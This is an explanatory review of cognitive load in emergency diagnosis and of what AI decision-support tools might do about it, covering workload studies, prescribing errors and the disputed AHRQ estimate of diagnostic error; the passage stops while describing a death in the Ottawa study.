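# Clinicians' cognitive load and AI decision support in emergency diagnosis

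## Emergency diagnosis, cognitive load and the tools meant to help

An emergency department (ED) is the hospital unit that sees unscheduled patients, most of whom arrive without a settled diagnosis. Its clinicians work out what is wrong, or at least what is dangerous, and then choose a disposition: discharge, admission or transfer. EDs are prone to diagnostic error, meaning a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or delayed. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study from a Swiss hospital, attributes this to ED clinicians having to decide under time pressure, with incomplete information, and while treating other patients. Software can now read a medical record and propose diagnoses. Its advocates hope it will relieve some of that strain, but whether it can depends on what makes emergency diagnosis hard.

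### One patient, from triage to disposition

An invented patient, a 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, has felt constantly dizzy since yesterday morning. She takes seven medicines but can name only three. Nobody in the ED knows that her cardiologist raised the dose of one of her blood-pressure tablets two weeks ago. He works at a hospital across the city, which keeps her records on a different computer system.

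At triage a nurse sorts patients by urgency. University of Michigan Health's *Adult Emergency Department Patient Guide* describes the usual routine, which is to ask about the complaint, then measure temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and sometimes do a first test if no treatment area is free. From this the nurse must judge how long the woman can safely wait, and "dizzy" gives little information. According to *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* (Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues, 2025), no single disorder explains more than 5 to 10 percent of such cases. About 15 percent of patients have a dangerous cause, and 3 to 5 percent have had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The nurse's note is also the first explanation the physician will read. If it mentions old ear trouble, the physician may anchor on that, which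 means staying too close to the first explanation even when later evidence points elsewhere.

The physician who picks up her chart already has eight other patients, and he needs to ask the right questions about her history. For decades, textbooks taught doctors to ask what the dizziness feels like (spinning, faintness, unsteadiness) and to infer the cause from the answer. That method has a poor record. In one study that Tarnutzer and colleagues review, more than half of acutely dizzy ED patients could not reliably say which type they had. *Guidelines for reasonable and appropriate care in the emergency department 3 (GRACE-3)* (Edlow, Carpenter and colleagues, 2023) sorts patients by timing and triggers instead. Continuous dizziness lasting more than 24 hours, spontaneous episodes, and brief episodes triggered by movement each have different likely causes and require a different examination.

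The physician uses that scheme only after considering general medical causes, such as a disturbed heart rhythm or a drug's side effect. Here the cardiologist's dose change could matter more than anything the physician finds at the bedside. He can telephone the other hospital, look for a shared portal, ask the daughter, or continue without the information.

If he carries on and finds nystagmus, an involuntary rhythmic jerking of the eyes, the examination to use is HINTS, because her dizziness is continuous. HINTS is a set of three bedside tests of eye movement and alignment. In one of them, the examiner turns the patient's head sharply and watches whether her eyes stay on target. In this kind of patient, a *normal* response points towards stroke and an abnormal one towards the inner ear. Someone without nystagmus would respond normally because her reflex is healthy, so the test would wrongly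 suggest a stroke. Tarnutzer and colleagues report that in properly chosen patients HINTS detects about 95 percent of strokes and correctly rules out stroke in about 93 percent of those without one. Edlow and colleagues concluded that it is inaccurate in routine use by emergency clinicians without special training, which most emergency physicians have not had.

He also orders blood tests and a heart tracing, and considers a scan. Computed tomography (CT) is quick and readily available, but it detects only about 42 percent of strokes at the back of the brain, according to *Leadership Perceptions, Educational Struggles and Barriers, and Effective Modalities for Teaching Vertigo*, a survey of US residency directors. Magnetic resonance imaging does better, but even its most sensitive sequence can miss up to a fifth of strokes in the first day or two. A clean scan therefore does not rule out a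 stroke, and he has to remember that when the result arrives, by which time he is with a wheezing child.

The clinician then decides the patient's disposition. An inner-ear disorder means treatment and discharge home, a stroke means admission, and a drug effect means a changed prescription and a check that she can stand without falling. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of handover failures, describes the move to a ward as a transfer of diagnostic reasoning and pending investigations as well as the patient. If he admits her and forgets to mention a doubt, it may never reach the next team.

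### Working memory and its three loads

Much of this visit relies on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory. The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s with classrooms in mind, and medical educators later took it up. *From Theory to Practice* (Szulewski, Howes and colleagues, 2021), which Sweller co-wrote, adapts the theory to clinical work, using resuscitation as its case.

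The fullest account of what the theory might mean for diagnosis is *Cognitive Load Theory and Its Impact on Diagnostic Accuracy*, an issue brief published in May 2024 by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to the brief, working memory holds five to nine pieces of information, of which a person can critically analyse about four at a time. Without effort to retain them, they fade within a minute. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, gives lower limits of four or five items, held for 10 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. By either estimate, the dizzy woman's case alone can fill a clinician's working memory. Experts cope because long-term memory has no such limit and holds schemas, organised patterns such as "what an inner-ear disorder looks like", which let them treat many findings as one item.

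The theory divides load into three parts. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the problem. The emergency physician James O'Shea illustrates it for colleagues by contrasting a dizzy elderly woman who has several illnesses with an otherwise healthy young man who has bronchitis. Extraneous load, which AHRQ calls extrinsic, comes from how information and work are arranged. Examples include a cluttered record screen, a noisy corridor and alerts about other patients. Germane load is the effort of building and using schemas. It is the least settled of the three. Young and Sewell (2015) note in *Applying cognitive load theory to medical education* that the original theory had only the other two, and some later theorists treat germane load as part of intrinsic load.

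For software designers, the useful distinction is between intrinsic and extraneous load, and a single fact can add to both. The woman's new dose is part of the problem and adds intrinsic load, while the twenty minutes of telephoning to learn of it add extraneous load. A tool that fetched the cardiologist's letter would cut extraneous load and leave the reasoning to the clinician. A tool that proposed the diagnosis would also take over some of the reasoning. Greengrass counts this as a gain because the clinician uses less germane effort, but trainees also become experts through that effort.

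AHRQ also distinguishes between pushed and pulled information. Pushed information reaches clinicians whether or not they want it, and includes messages, alerts, redundant record data, and remarks from colleagues and patients. Pulled information is what clinicians look for themselves, in the same record or in books and databases. Either can overload working memory. The two compete in the ED, for example when a physician searches for an old heart tracing (pull) while laboratory results for other patients appear on the same screen (push). Decision support is software that gives a clinician information, a warning or a suggestion about a particular patient, and it can be pushed or pulled. AHRQ warns that poorly integrated and visually complex decision support can itself cause overload.

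The brief uses dual-process theory to explain how overload could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The theory separates fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Slow thinking requires working memory, so an overloaded clinician falls back on fast thinking. In the brief's example, a hospital doctor dealing with duplicate charts and incoming messages recognises heart failure at once but overlooks the cough, slight fever and raised white-cell count that would have revealed pneumonia too. AHRQ adds that experienced physicians often diagnose accurately with fast thinking. The problem arises when a case requires slow thinking and the clinician has no capacity left for it.

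### Four kinds of tool

"AI for diagnosis" covers products that have little in common. The table sorts them by input and output. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read notes and write answers, summaries or lists of diagnoses.

| Kind of tool | Takes in | Gives out | For the dizzy woman |
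|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores and alerts | A fixed set of values, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results | A number, a risk category or a warning | A warning about low blood pressure |
| Differential diagnosis generators | Symptoms and findings that the clinician enters | A list of possible conditions | Stroke, inner-ear disorder, drug effect, rhythm disturbance |
| Retrieval tools | A question, or the patient's identity | Existing information from the record or the medical literature | The cardiologist's letter with the new dose |
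| LLM assistants | Free text: notes, letters, questions | New text: a summary, an answer, a list of diagnoses | A paragraph linking the new dose to the dizziness |

Real products mix these. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, software first finds relevant passages and an LLM then writes its answer from them.

Each kind of tool fails in a different way. A risk score cannot use a fact outside its fixed inputs. A diagnosis generator works from what the clinician typed, so if he never learned of the dose change, the list will not reflect it. A retrieval tool may miss the letter, but any document it shows is real and he can read it. An LLM assistant can write a fluent sentence that no document supports. Greengrass, otherwise an enthusiast, concedes that LLMs can do relatively poorly on uncurated clinical data, and that clinicians then have the extra work of checking misleading suggestions.

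Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Over-reliance is the resulting behaviour, as when a physician sees "inner-ear disorder" at the top of a list of suggested diagnoses and skips the eye examination.

### The case for AI support, as five claims

The usual argument for these tools starts from the limits of human memory and ends with better care. Greengrass makes it in nearly that form: people can weigh a handful of possibilities at once, software can weigh thousands, so software should improve diagnosis. His is a narrative review that deliberately leaves AI's documented limitations to other authors, and the argument passes quickly over several steps, any of which could fail. Laid out in full, it makes five claims:

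1. Emergency clinicians work under high cognitive load.
2. High load causes diagnostic errors.
3. The tool supplies what the clinician is missing.
4. Clinicians use the tool well.
5. Patients do better.

These claims are partly independent. A tool could help patients by providing information the physician lacked, even if load had nothing to do with their misdiagnoses. And the first four claims could all be true without patients benefiting, if the tool prevented only errors that someone would have caught the next morning anyway.

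Researchers measure clinicians' cognitive load at work with questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, or with bodily signs such as pupil size and heart rate variability. In *Experienced cognitive load in the emergency department. A prospective study*, Appelboom, Groenen and colleagues (2025) followed 14 internal medicine residents in three Dutch EDs and expected to find high load. The residents gave a median mental effort of 1 on a scale from 1 to 9 when asked straight after each of 592 decisions, but 5.5 when asked about a whole shift. Load may build up over hours without showing in any single decision, and residents may be reluctant to admit to strain. The low figure also calls for caution because only 3 of the 592 decisions were classed as "diagnosis", and most of the rest were matters like ordering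 tests and prescribing.

To show that load *causes* errors, researchers have to change the load and measure the effect on errors. Reviews of records can count errors, but busy shifts may also bring sicker patients, so a link between load and errors in the records would prove little. AHRQ proposes experiments in which clinicians work through vignettes (written patient cases) amid interruptions and alarms, while researchers confirm that load has risen and count the mistakes. It also proposes studies on real shifts, using heart monitors, questionnaires and a later check of the charts. The agency found surprisingly little research of either kind, so its conclusion that high load "likely does impact diagnostic accuracy" is a judgement made with little direct evidence. The dizzy woman's case suggests another explanation for errors. A physician who has never learned to read the head-impulse test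 can misread it even in a silent room with no other patients. Teaching may remedy that error, as Tarnutzer and colleagues report high accuracy among ED physicians after two to six hours of training.

Researchers can test whether a tool supplies what is missing by running it on past cases with known outcomes, and by studying whether retrieval tools find the facts that mattered. But if they give the software a tidy summary that already includes the dose change, they have done the hardest part of the search themselves. Software that reads notes also cannot report what was never recorded, such as an eye movement that nobody looked for, though it could remind the physician to look.

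Testing whether physicians use an AI tool well requires randomised experiments in which some physicians have the tool and others do not. Physicians can err by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice, so some cases should include output that the researchers know to be wrong. If every suggestion were correct, physicians who accepted them all without question would appear to use the tool best.

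Only trials in working emergency departments can show that a tool improves outcomes for patients. These trials need to compare missed strokes, return visits, deaths, needless scans and waiting times with and without the tool, and they have to be large. Among 1,000 dizzy patients, perhaps 30 to 50 are having a stroke. If emergency clinicians miss roughly a third of these, as Tarnutzer and colleagues report for strokes at the back of the brain, they miss 10 to 17. A tool that halved that number would prevent five to nine missed strokes per 1,000 patients, a real benefit that a trial in one hospital could easily fail to detect.

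## Observation of emergency clinicians at work

Researchers can study the demands of an emergency shift by following clinicians with a stopwatch or by using time stamps from hospital computers. Both methods record conditions that could raise cognitive load, such as the number of patients a clinician is looking after, the time spent at a screen, and how often someone interrupts a task, but neither measures cognitive load itself.

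### Patients per hour and patients at once

Older estimates mostly put an emergency physician's pace at 2.4 to 3.3 patients an hour. *Physician Productivity and Supervision* (Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton, 2023) points out that those figures are 20 to 40 years old and came from generalisation and conjecture. *Predictors of Emergency Physician Productivity in a National Emergency Medicine Group* (Oskvarek and colleagues, 2025) used much better data, from 184 EDs in 24 US states in 2021 and 2022. The average across 234,146 shifts and 2,099 physicians was 1.94 patients an hour, according to Physician's Weekly.

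The number of patients a physician sees per hour varies a good deal from place to place. *How productive emergency physicians work* interviewed eight physicians chosen for their high output, who saw only about one patient an hour. *The Effect of Hospital Boarding on Emergency Medicine Residency Productivity* reports that residents, who are still in specialist training, slowed from 1.25 patients an hour in 2017 to 0.93 in 2021.

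A fast pace does not necessarily mean a heavy cognitive load. In *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger?*, the residents who saw more patients per hour saw less complex ones. Speed also did no visible harm in the 184 EDs, where a faster pace was associated with slightly fewer patients returning within 72 hours. Patel, a medical director who reviewed the study, cautions that this count misses patients who returned to a hospital outside the group. The study also left out teaching sites and shifts with a single physician.

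The number of patients a clinician carries at once is a closer measure of the load on working memory, but fewer counts have been published. At a district hospital in Cape Town, clinicians had a median of 1.5 patients at a time over the whole shift, 2 in the middle of it and 3 at the peak, according to *Active patient queue dynamics in a district hospital emergency centre*. The physician who met the dizzy woman had far more, with eight other patients. Eight still seems realistic for a busy American department, because the average number of patients at once equals the number of new patients per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays under the physician's care. Two new patients an hour, at four hours each, makes eight.

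### Time on the record

For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026), Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues had a trained observer shadow 20 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) for one day shift each at a large ED in Los Angeles. The physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift at a computer, 26.9% with patients, 15.9% talking to staff and 9.5% on the telephone. The figure for patients is probably a little high, because the observer waited outside each room and counted all the physician's time inside as patient care. In 150 hours of observation, the longest unbroken stay at any bedside was under 22 minutes.

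Computer logs showed that physicians spent a median of 1.3 more hours on the electronic record after their shifts, which brought their total computer time to about 30 minutes per scheduled hour. These observations date from 2019, when the physicians dictated notes to voice-recognition software. The findings may differ in departments that now use AI to draft notes from recorded conversations.

Logs can also show how clinicians spend their computer time. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35,187 visits to three EDs in the Yale New Haven system in 2022. The attending physician spent a median of 6.82 minutes per visit in the patient's electronic record. Writing notes took 3.72 minutes and entering orders took 0.60. Reading the existing record took 1.05 minutes, and less than 17 seconds in a quarter of visits. The study did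 not count the time of residents or physician assistants, who shared the care in over half the visits and may have read more. When one attending handed a patient over to another, the visit took about two extra minutes of record time.

Those figures limit how much time different tools could save. Software that drafts notes could save up to almost four minutes per patient, while a retrieval tool that made reading instantaneous would save an attending physician about one. The better argument for retrieval is that it might find something that a one-minute look misses, and Iscoe and colleagues suspect that a minute is too short for records that keep getting longer and more repetitive. The logs also omit searches made outside the hospital's own record, such as the telephone call the physician would make to find the new dose in the dizzy woman's case.

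### How often someone interrupts

In *Emergency Physician Use of Cognitive Strategies to Manage Interruptions* (2017), Ratwani and colleagues watched 18 attending physicians for two hours each in three urban academic EDs. They recorded the source of each interruption, the task it interrupted and the physician's response. Physicians averaged 12.5 interruptions an hour. Most came from nurses, residents and other attending physicians who walked up and spoke to them, often while they were at the computer.

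The researchers sorted physicians' responses to interruptions into four kinds: dropping the current task, continuing it while dealing with the interruption, refusing the interruption, or postponing it. Physicians dropped the task at once in 75.4% of cases and did both together in 22.2%. They refused or postponed the interruption in less than 2%. Even when physicians did both, the original task probably didn't get their continuous attention. *Can You Multitask?* (2016), a review of research from several fields, concludes that people can do two tasks at once only when the behaviour has become fully automatic. Otherwise they switch rapidly between small pieces of each. If facts held in working memory fade within a minute, as the AHRQ brief states, a short question about another patient could make a physician lose a half-formed line of thought.

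Other observers have counted somewhat fewer interruptions. Three older studies cited in *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* found 9.7 to 11.1 an hour, and the rate rose with the number of patients a physician was managing. A 2010 study of an Australian teaching hospital found 6.6 an hour. According to Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, doctors there returned late or not at all to many of the interrupted tasks.

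Physicians should not necessarily refuse more interruptions, since some are useful, such as a nurse's report that a patient's blood pressure has dropped. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found several in which interruptions carried information that the patient's care depended on. Only one of the 19 directly examined errors in a task, and the reviewers concluded that the research does not establish that distraction harms patients. The interruption rate still matters for designing decision support, because each software alert adds to the dozen interruptions an hour that a physician already gets from colleagues.

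### Prescribing errors in Sydney

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) measured errors in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*. Two observers shadowed 36 physicians in the emergency department of a Sydney teaching hospital for 120 hours in 2014, during weekday day shifts and in sessions of up to three hours. They recorded every task, interruption and period of multitasking on a handheld computer that time-stamped each entry. Each physician also took a working memory test, scored out of 75, in which they judged whether sums were correct while remembering letters. After each session, the observers asked how much the physician had slept in the past 24 hours and whether that was normal for them.

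The study counted only prescribing errors. While an observer was present, 28 of the physicians wrote 239 orders for 69 patients on paper charts. A hospital pharmacist who had not seen the observers' data reviewed the orders, and a second pharmacist verified every clinical error. They found 208 errors. Of these, 181 were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing maximum dose. The other 27 were clinical, meaning a wrong drug, dose or strength, or a duplicate. For example, one physician prescribed the anti-sickness drug metoclopramide to a patient with Parkinson's disease, which the drug can make worse. The raters classed 94% of all the errors as minor or insignificant.

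The table gives the rate ratios, where 2 means twice as many errors per order. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Factor | Clinical errors (27) | Legal and procedural errors (181) |
|---|---|---|
| Any interruption while prescribing | 2.82 (1.23 to 6.49) | 1.08 (0.77 to 1.51) |
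| Any multitasking while prescribing | 1.91 (0.79 to 4.65) | 1.86 (1.35 to 2.56) |
| Below-average sleep, compared with average | 16.44 (4.84 to 55.81) | 1.33 (0.76 to 2.30) |
| Working-memory score 10 points higher | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) |

The paper's abstract reports ratios of 2.82 for interruptions and 1.86 for multitasking without making clear that the first is for clinical errors and the second for procedural errors. Interruptions were associated with more clinical errors but had no visible association with procedural ones. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that this is because choosing a drug needs working memory, while writing an abbreviation is close to automatic. Their explanation fits cognitive load theory well, but it fits the multitasking results less well, because multitasking had almost the same ratio for both types of error and the clinical ratio was only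 less certain.

The effect sizes are not very reliable because the statistical model estimated ten effects from only 27 clinical errors. For example, it estimated that the most junior doctors made 56 times as many clinical errors as consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761. The sixteenfold estimate for poor sleep comes from the same model and rests on 11 sessions in which a physician reported sleeping less than usual. It is reasonable to believe that tired doctors prescribed worse, but not that the effect was sixteenfold. The department's workload, measured as patients per doctor and adjusted for urgency, was not associated with either kind of error.

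The physicians were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. The rate in Ratwani's American study, 12.5, is probably higher partly because the two studies defined interruptions differently. Westbrook and colleagues counted an interruption only if it made the physician change tasks, and applying that definition to Ratwani's data lowers the rate to about nine.

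Interruptions and errors may also go together because difficult prescriptions lead to both. A difficult prescription could be more prone to error, and it takes longer to write, which leaves more time for someone to interrupt. The researchers adjusted for the patient's age, as a rough sign of complexity, and for the doctor's age, seniority, sleep and memory score, but they had no direct measure of how hard each order was. Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide when the interruption comes, and experiments of that kind on diagnosis have not always found harm.

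Even if interruptions cause prescribing errors, diagnosis is a different sort of task. A prescription takes a few minutes and leaves a written order that a pharmacist can check against known rules, whereas a diagnosis builds up over hours, through several conversations and test results, and the right answer may not be known until days later. An interruption while writing a dose is almost always a nuisance, but one during a diagnosis may bring the result that settles it. Of the prescribing errors, the clinical ones are more like diagnostic errors. A physician who gives metoclopramide to someone with Parkinson's disease has failed to connect a fact about the patient with a decision, and one who overlooks the dizzy woman's new dose would be making much the same mistake. There were 27 clinical errors in the study, and not all of them were of this kind.

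### The same physician, busier and less busy

Patients can be sicker as well as more numerous during busy hours, and observation alone cannot separate the two effects. Ratwani and colleagues did not need to separate them because they only described what happened. Westbrook and colleagues used statistical adjustment. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, an economics working paper whose authors include Filip Matějka, looked for situations in which the load varied by chance.

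One study used the records of 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, from July 2017 to June 2019, with a log of every click by 610 clinicians, most of them residents. It examined the load from a clinician's other patients at a given moment, and held fatigue constant as far as possible by comparing decisions made equally far into a shift.

To measure load, the researchers first scored how demanding each patient's case looked before any physician had worked on it. The score came from a statistical model that used the patient's complaint, vital signs, triage category and medical history to predict the number of orders, the time spent on notes and the number of specialist consultations. A physician's load while deciding about one patient is the sum of the scores of all the *other* patients whose charts that physician has acted on in the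 past 90 minutes. For example, if a physician deciding about the dizzy woman has dealt with three other patients in that time, who score 2, 3 and 5, the load is 10, however demanding her own case turns out to be. The number of patients accounted for 86% of the variation in load, and how demanding they were accounted for the rest.

The analysis therefore compares the same physician on different occasions, seeing patients with the same complaint and triage category at the same hour, day of the week and point in the shift. The remaining variation in load comes mostly from which other patients happened to arrive. Physicians took the next patient from a board that showed the complaint, urgency and wait, though they could in theory have biased the comparison by choosing easier patients when busy. Handel and colleagues checked whether patients' other characteristics predicted their physician's load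 and found only a very slight relation.

When their load was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an ordinary moment and a busy one, physicians ordered 4% more diagnostic tests at a time. The mix of tests changed more than the total. In the busiest fifth of moments, physicians ordered about 18% more of the 25 most common tests and about 17% fewer of all other tests than in the least busy fifth. For chest pain, they ordered more of the standard blood tests for heart damage and more chest imaging. Orders for medicines did not change, which suggests that physicians were not simply ordering more of everything. They also spent 7% less time on each session of note editing.

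The paper explains this with a model in which a physician can narrow down the possible diagnoses either by thinking or by ordering tests. Each piece of information, from either source, halves the range of possibilities. Load makes thinking harder but doesn't make tests any harder to order, so a loaded physician thinks less and tests more. The extra tests don't fully make up for the reduced thinking, which leaves the physician less certain and makes admitting the patient to hospital more attractive as a precaution against a wrong diagnosis.

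The admissions results show the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in load was associated with a 9% higher chance of admission, or about two percentage points on a base of 24%. Physicians were 28% more likely to admit a patient when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. The additional patients admitted were healthier than those usually admitted and about half as likely to be in the "emergent" triage category, as one would expect if physicians were being cautious. Crowding does not seem to explain the increase, since the number of patients in the ED was much the same whether a physician's load was high or low.

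The 28% figure for admissions should be read more cautiously than the figures for tests. The researchers measured load at the moment a test was ordered, but for admissions they used the highest load the physician reached during the visit. A longer visit allows more time for a high peak, and patients who are eventually admitted may well have longer visits, so part of the association could arise without load affecting anyone's judgement. The association also varied by complaint. Among patients with abdominal pain, the difference in admissions between the top and bottom tenths was 50%, while for chest pain no clear pattern appeared.

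It is harder to say how much worse clinicians' thinking became. The researchers measured how far each set of early orders narrowed down the diagnoses that usually follow from a given complaint. One standard deviation more load reduced that narrowing by 2%, a tiny effect that they translate into a 0.7% increase in the number of plausible diagnoses. The measure also treats the final recorded diagnosis as correct, so a confident wrong diagnosis would count as a success. The researchers did not check whether patients got the right diagnosis. Readmissions within 30 days did not change with load, and the data were too limited to show whether deaths did.

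A shortage of time, rather than of working memory, could also explain the findings. A physician with ten patients has less time for each than a physician with four, and ordering the standard set of tests straight away is a sensible way to save time. Handel and colleagues' data cannot easily separate the two explanations. The distinction matters for software because a tool that presents information more clearly would help with overloaded working memory, but if it takes two minutes to read, it would make a shortage of time worse.

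Some remedies would need no diagnostic software. *Optimal use of limited cognitive resources produces bias and noise*, a preprint that also analyses orders in an ED, reports that load made orders more skewed and more variable, and that both problems were smallest when several clinicians contributed to a patient's care. Handel and colleagues simulated another option, assigning each new patient to the physician on shift with the lowest load. They estimated that this would reduce diagnostic tests per visit by 18% and lower admissions from 23.8% to 22.2%. Like the admissions result, this estimate relies on the highest load during each visit, and the study did not test the method in a department.

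## Reviews of records: how often emergency diagnoses are wrong

Researchers count diagnostic errors by searching past records for signs that the first diagnosis was wrong, because an observer in the ED can count interruptions but usually cannot tell whether a diagnosis is right.

### How researchers find errors afterwards

Suppose the dizzy woman's physician diagnoses an inner-ear disorder and sends her home, when she has had a small stroke. Whether a study of diagnostic error includes her case depends on what happens to her next and which records the researchers use.

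Many researchers list the patients who returned within a set time, often 72 hours, and check whether the first diagnosis was wrong. The woman would count only if she came back soon enough, and to the same hospital. She might instead go to her cardiologist's hospital across the city, die at home, or recover without anyone learning of the stroke. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for AHRQ, reports that more than a third of misdiagnosed patients may go next to a different hospital.

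Two studies at the same two Ottawa hospitals give an idea of the undercount. In one, researchers followed up 97% of their patients over two weeks and found preventable harm from diagnostic error in 2.0%. The other relied mainly on return visits within seven days and found such harm in 0.11%. *Incidence, Predictors, and Outcomes of Emergency Surgery Following a Return Visit*, a narrower search of 454,330 ED visits, found that only 0.05% of discharged patients came back and needed emergency surgery.

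Researchers can also compare the ED's diagnosis with the one a patient has on leaving the hospital. This works only for admitted patients, so it would miss the woman. It can also count differences that are nobody's mistake, which is why *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* uses the term "discrepancies" rather than "errors". *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* points out that calling the first diagnosis wrong assumes the later one is better. The later one isn't always better. In a Swiss study of patients with vague symptoms, cited by Newman-Toker and colleagues, ward teams corrected 9% of ED diagnoses but changed another 4% from right to wrong.

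Most of these methods end with a reviewer reading the chart and judging whether the physician erred. Reviewers can judge only what the physician wrote down, and charts tend to lack the relevant details when an error occurred. If the physician wrote "neurological examination normal" in the woman's chart, a reviewer can't tell whether they tested her eye movements badly or not at all.

An autopsy shows more reliably whether a diagnosis was wrong, but only for patients who died. Autopsies would therefore leave out most of the serious harm from missed strokes. In American malpractice claims, 71% of the patients seriously harmed by a missed stroke were permanently disabled and 29% died.

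Malpractice claims contain unusually full accounts of what went wrong, but they cover only cases in which somebody sued and don't count the patients whose care went well. Severe harm is over-represented, as are errors that are easy to prove, such as missing a fracture that is visible on an old X-ray. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that American EDs misdiagnose more than 800,000 harmless inner-ear disorders a year and miss fewer than 100,000 fractures, yet fractures regularly top the lists of errors in claims and inner-ear disorders do not appear in the top ten. Missed strokes in dizzy patients may also be under-represented, because emergency clinicians miss them so often that a court may not regard a miss as substandard care.

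### The AHRQ estimate

Newman-Toker and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reviewed 279 studies, most of which deal with a single disease. They based their overall rates of error and harm on three studies from outside the United States, with a total of 1,758 patients.

The error rate of 5.7% combines one figure for discharged patients with another for admitted ones. The first comes from a hospital in Tenerife in 2004, where 250 of 32,523 patients came back unexpectedly within 72 hours. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20% of them, and in 4% of a comparison group of 250 patients who had not come back. Because so few patients returned, the rate for all discharged patients, about 4.1%, is close to the comparison group's. It therefore depends on roughly ten patients with errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

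The figure for admitted patients comes from a 2019 Swiss study led by Hautz, which compared ED and hospital discharge diagnoses for 755 people. The diagnoses differed in 42% of cases, and the researchers judged the difference clinically meaningful in 12.3%. The review counts that 12.3% as errors. The weighted average of 4.1% and 12.3% is 5.7% if about a fifth of patients are admitted. It would be about 5.1% at the American admission rate of 12.4% that the review uses elsewhere.

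The harm rate of 2.0%, the higher of the two Ottawa figures, comes from ten patients out of 503. The reviewers consider it a minimum, partly because the Ottawa researchers classed harm from treating the wrong disease as a treatment error. But the study recruited only from the parts of the ED that handle more urgent cases, so its rate could be higher than the rate for ordinary visits.

Serious harm means death or permanent disability. The 0.3% rate is the average of two calculations. One multiplies the harm rate by the share of harms that are serious, and the other multiplies the death rate by 1.4 to 1.7 to allow for disabled survivors. Newman-Toker and colleagues then applied all the rates to the 130 million ED visits Americans make each year.

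| Outcome | Share of visits | Patients per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error | 5.7% | 7.4 million | 5.1 to 10.2 million |
| Preventable harm | 2.0% | 2.6 million | 1.1 to 5.2 million |
| Serious harm | 0.3% | 371,000 | 142,000 to 909,000 |
| Death | 0.2% | 250,000 | 130,000 to 520,000 |

The range for deaths is the review's "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4% multiplied by 130 million. None of the ranges accounts for the possibility that emergency care in Tenerife in 2004 was unlike that in an American hospital today.

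### What emergency physicians objected to

The day before the review was published, the American College of Emergency Physicians and other societies protested in their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) that it misunderstands the emergency physician's job. That job is to look for threats to life, stabilise the patient and pass the case on, often with a diagnosis that everyone knows is preliminary. In their view, a physician who rules out a heart attack and writes "chest pain" has made no error if another doctor later finds the cause.

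The Swiss study partly answers this objection because it excluded differences that had no clinical meaning. But, as the societies also point out, it did not establish whether the final diagnosis could have been made by the time the patient left the ED. This matters for decision support because no tool could have prevented an error if the correct diagnosis depended on a test result from the following week.

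The societies also object to the foreign data. Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011, and Switzerland still had none. *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors*, a critique in the college's magazine, ACEP Now (2023), adds that residents and doctors from other specialties saw nearly 90% of the Tenerife patients, and that only 2% of patients had a CT scan. Such a department seems unlikely to have the same error rate as a modern American one, though the rates could still be similar for other reasons. Newman-Toker and colleagues saw no clear difference between American and foreign results in studies of single diseases. Susan Peterson, an emergency physician who co-wrote the review, conceded the lack of American studies, which she called "a huge gap in the literature", according to Advisory Board (2022).

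Another objection came from Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, who told ACEP Now (2023) that the error rate would mean one missed diagnosis per physician per shift, far more than he had seen while running the conferences at which hospitals discuss deaths and complications. His arithmetic is right, since the review's rate is one error in 18 patients. But most of those errors would never be discussed at such a conference. By the review's calculation, 96% of diagnostic errors in Tenerife were in patients who did not come back.

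Researchers who study diagnostic error were divided too. Hardeep Singh, who has measured it since 2005, accused the reviewers of cherry-picking. Mark Graber, who peer-reviewed the report, thought they had been honest about how few studies they had. Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) acknowledged in a letter to emergency physicians that the evidence was imperfect, but noted that the estimated error rates were very similar to those in primary care and on hospital wards.

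### One death among 503 patients

The estimate of 250,000 deaths caused the most anger. It starts from one death among the 503 patients in the Ottawa study, a rate of 0.2%. The patient who died had arrived with chest pain and a raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The ED referred the patient to cardiology, according to ACEP Now (2023), but the cause was an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

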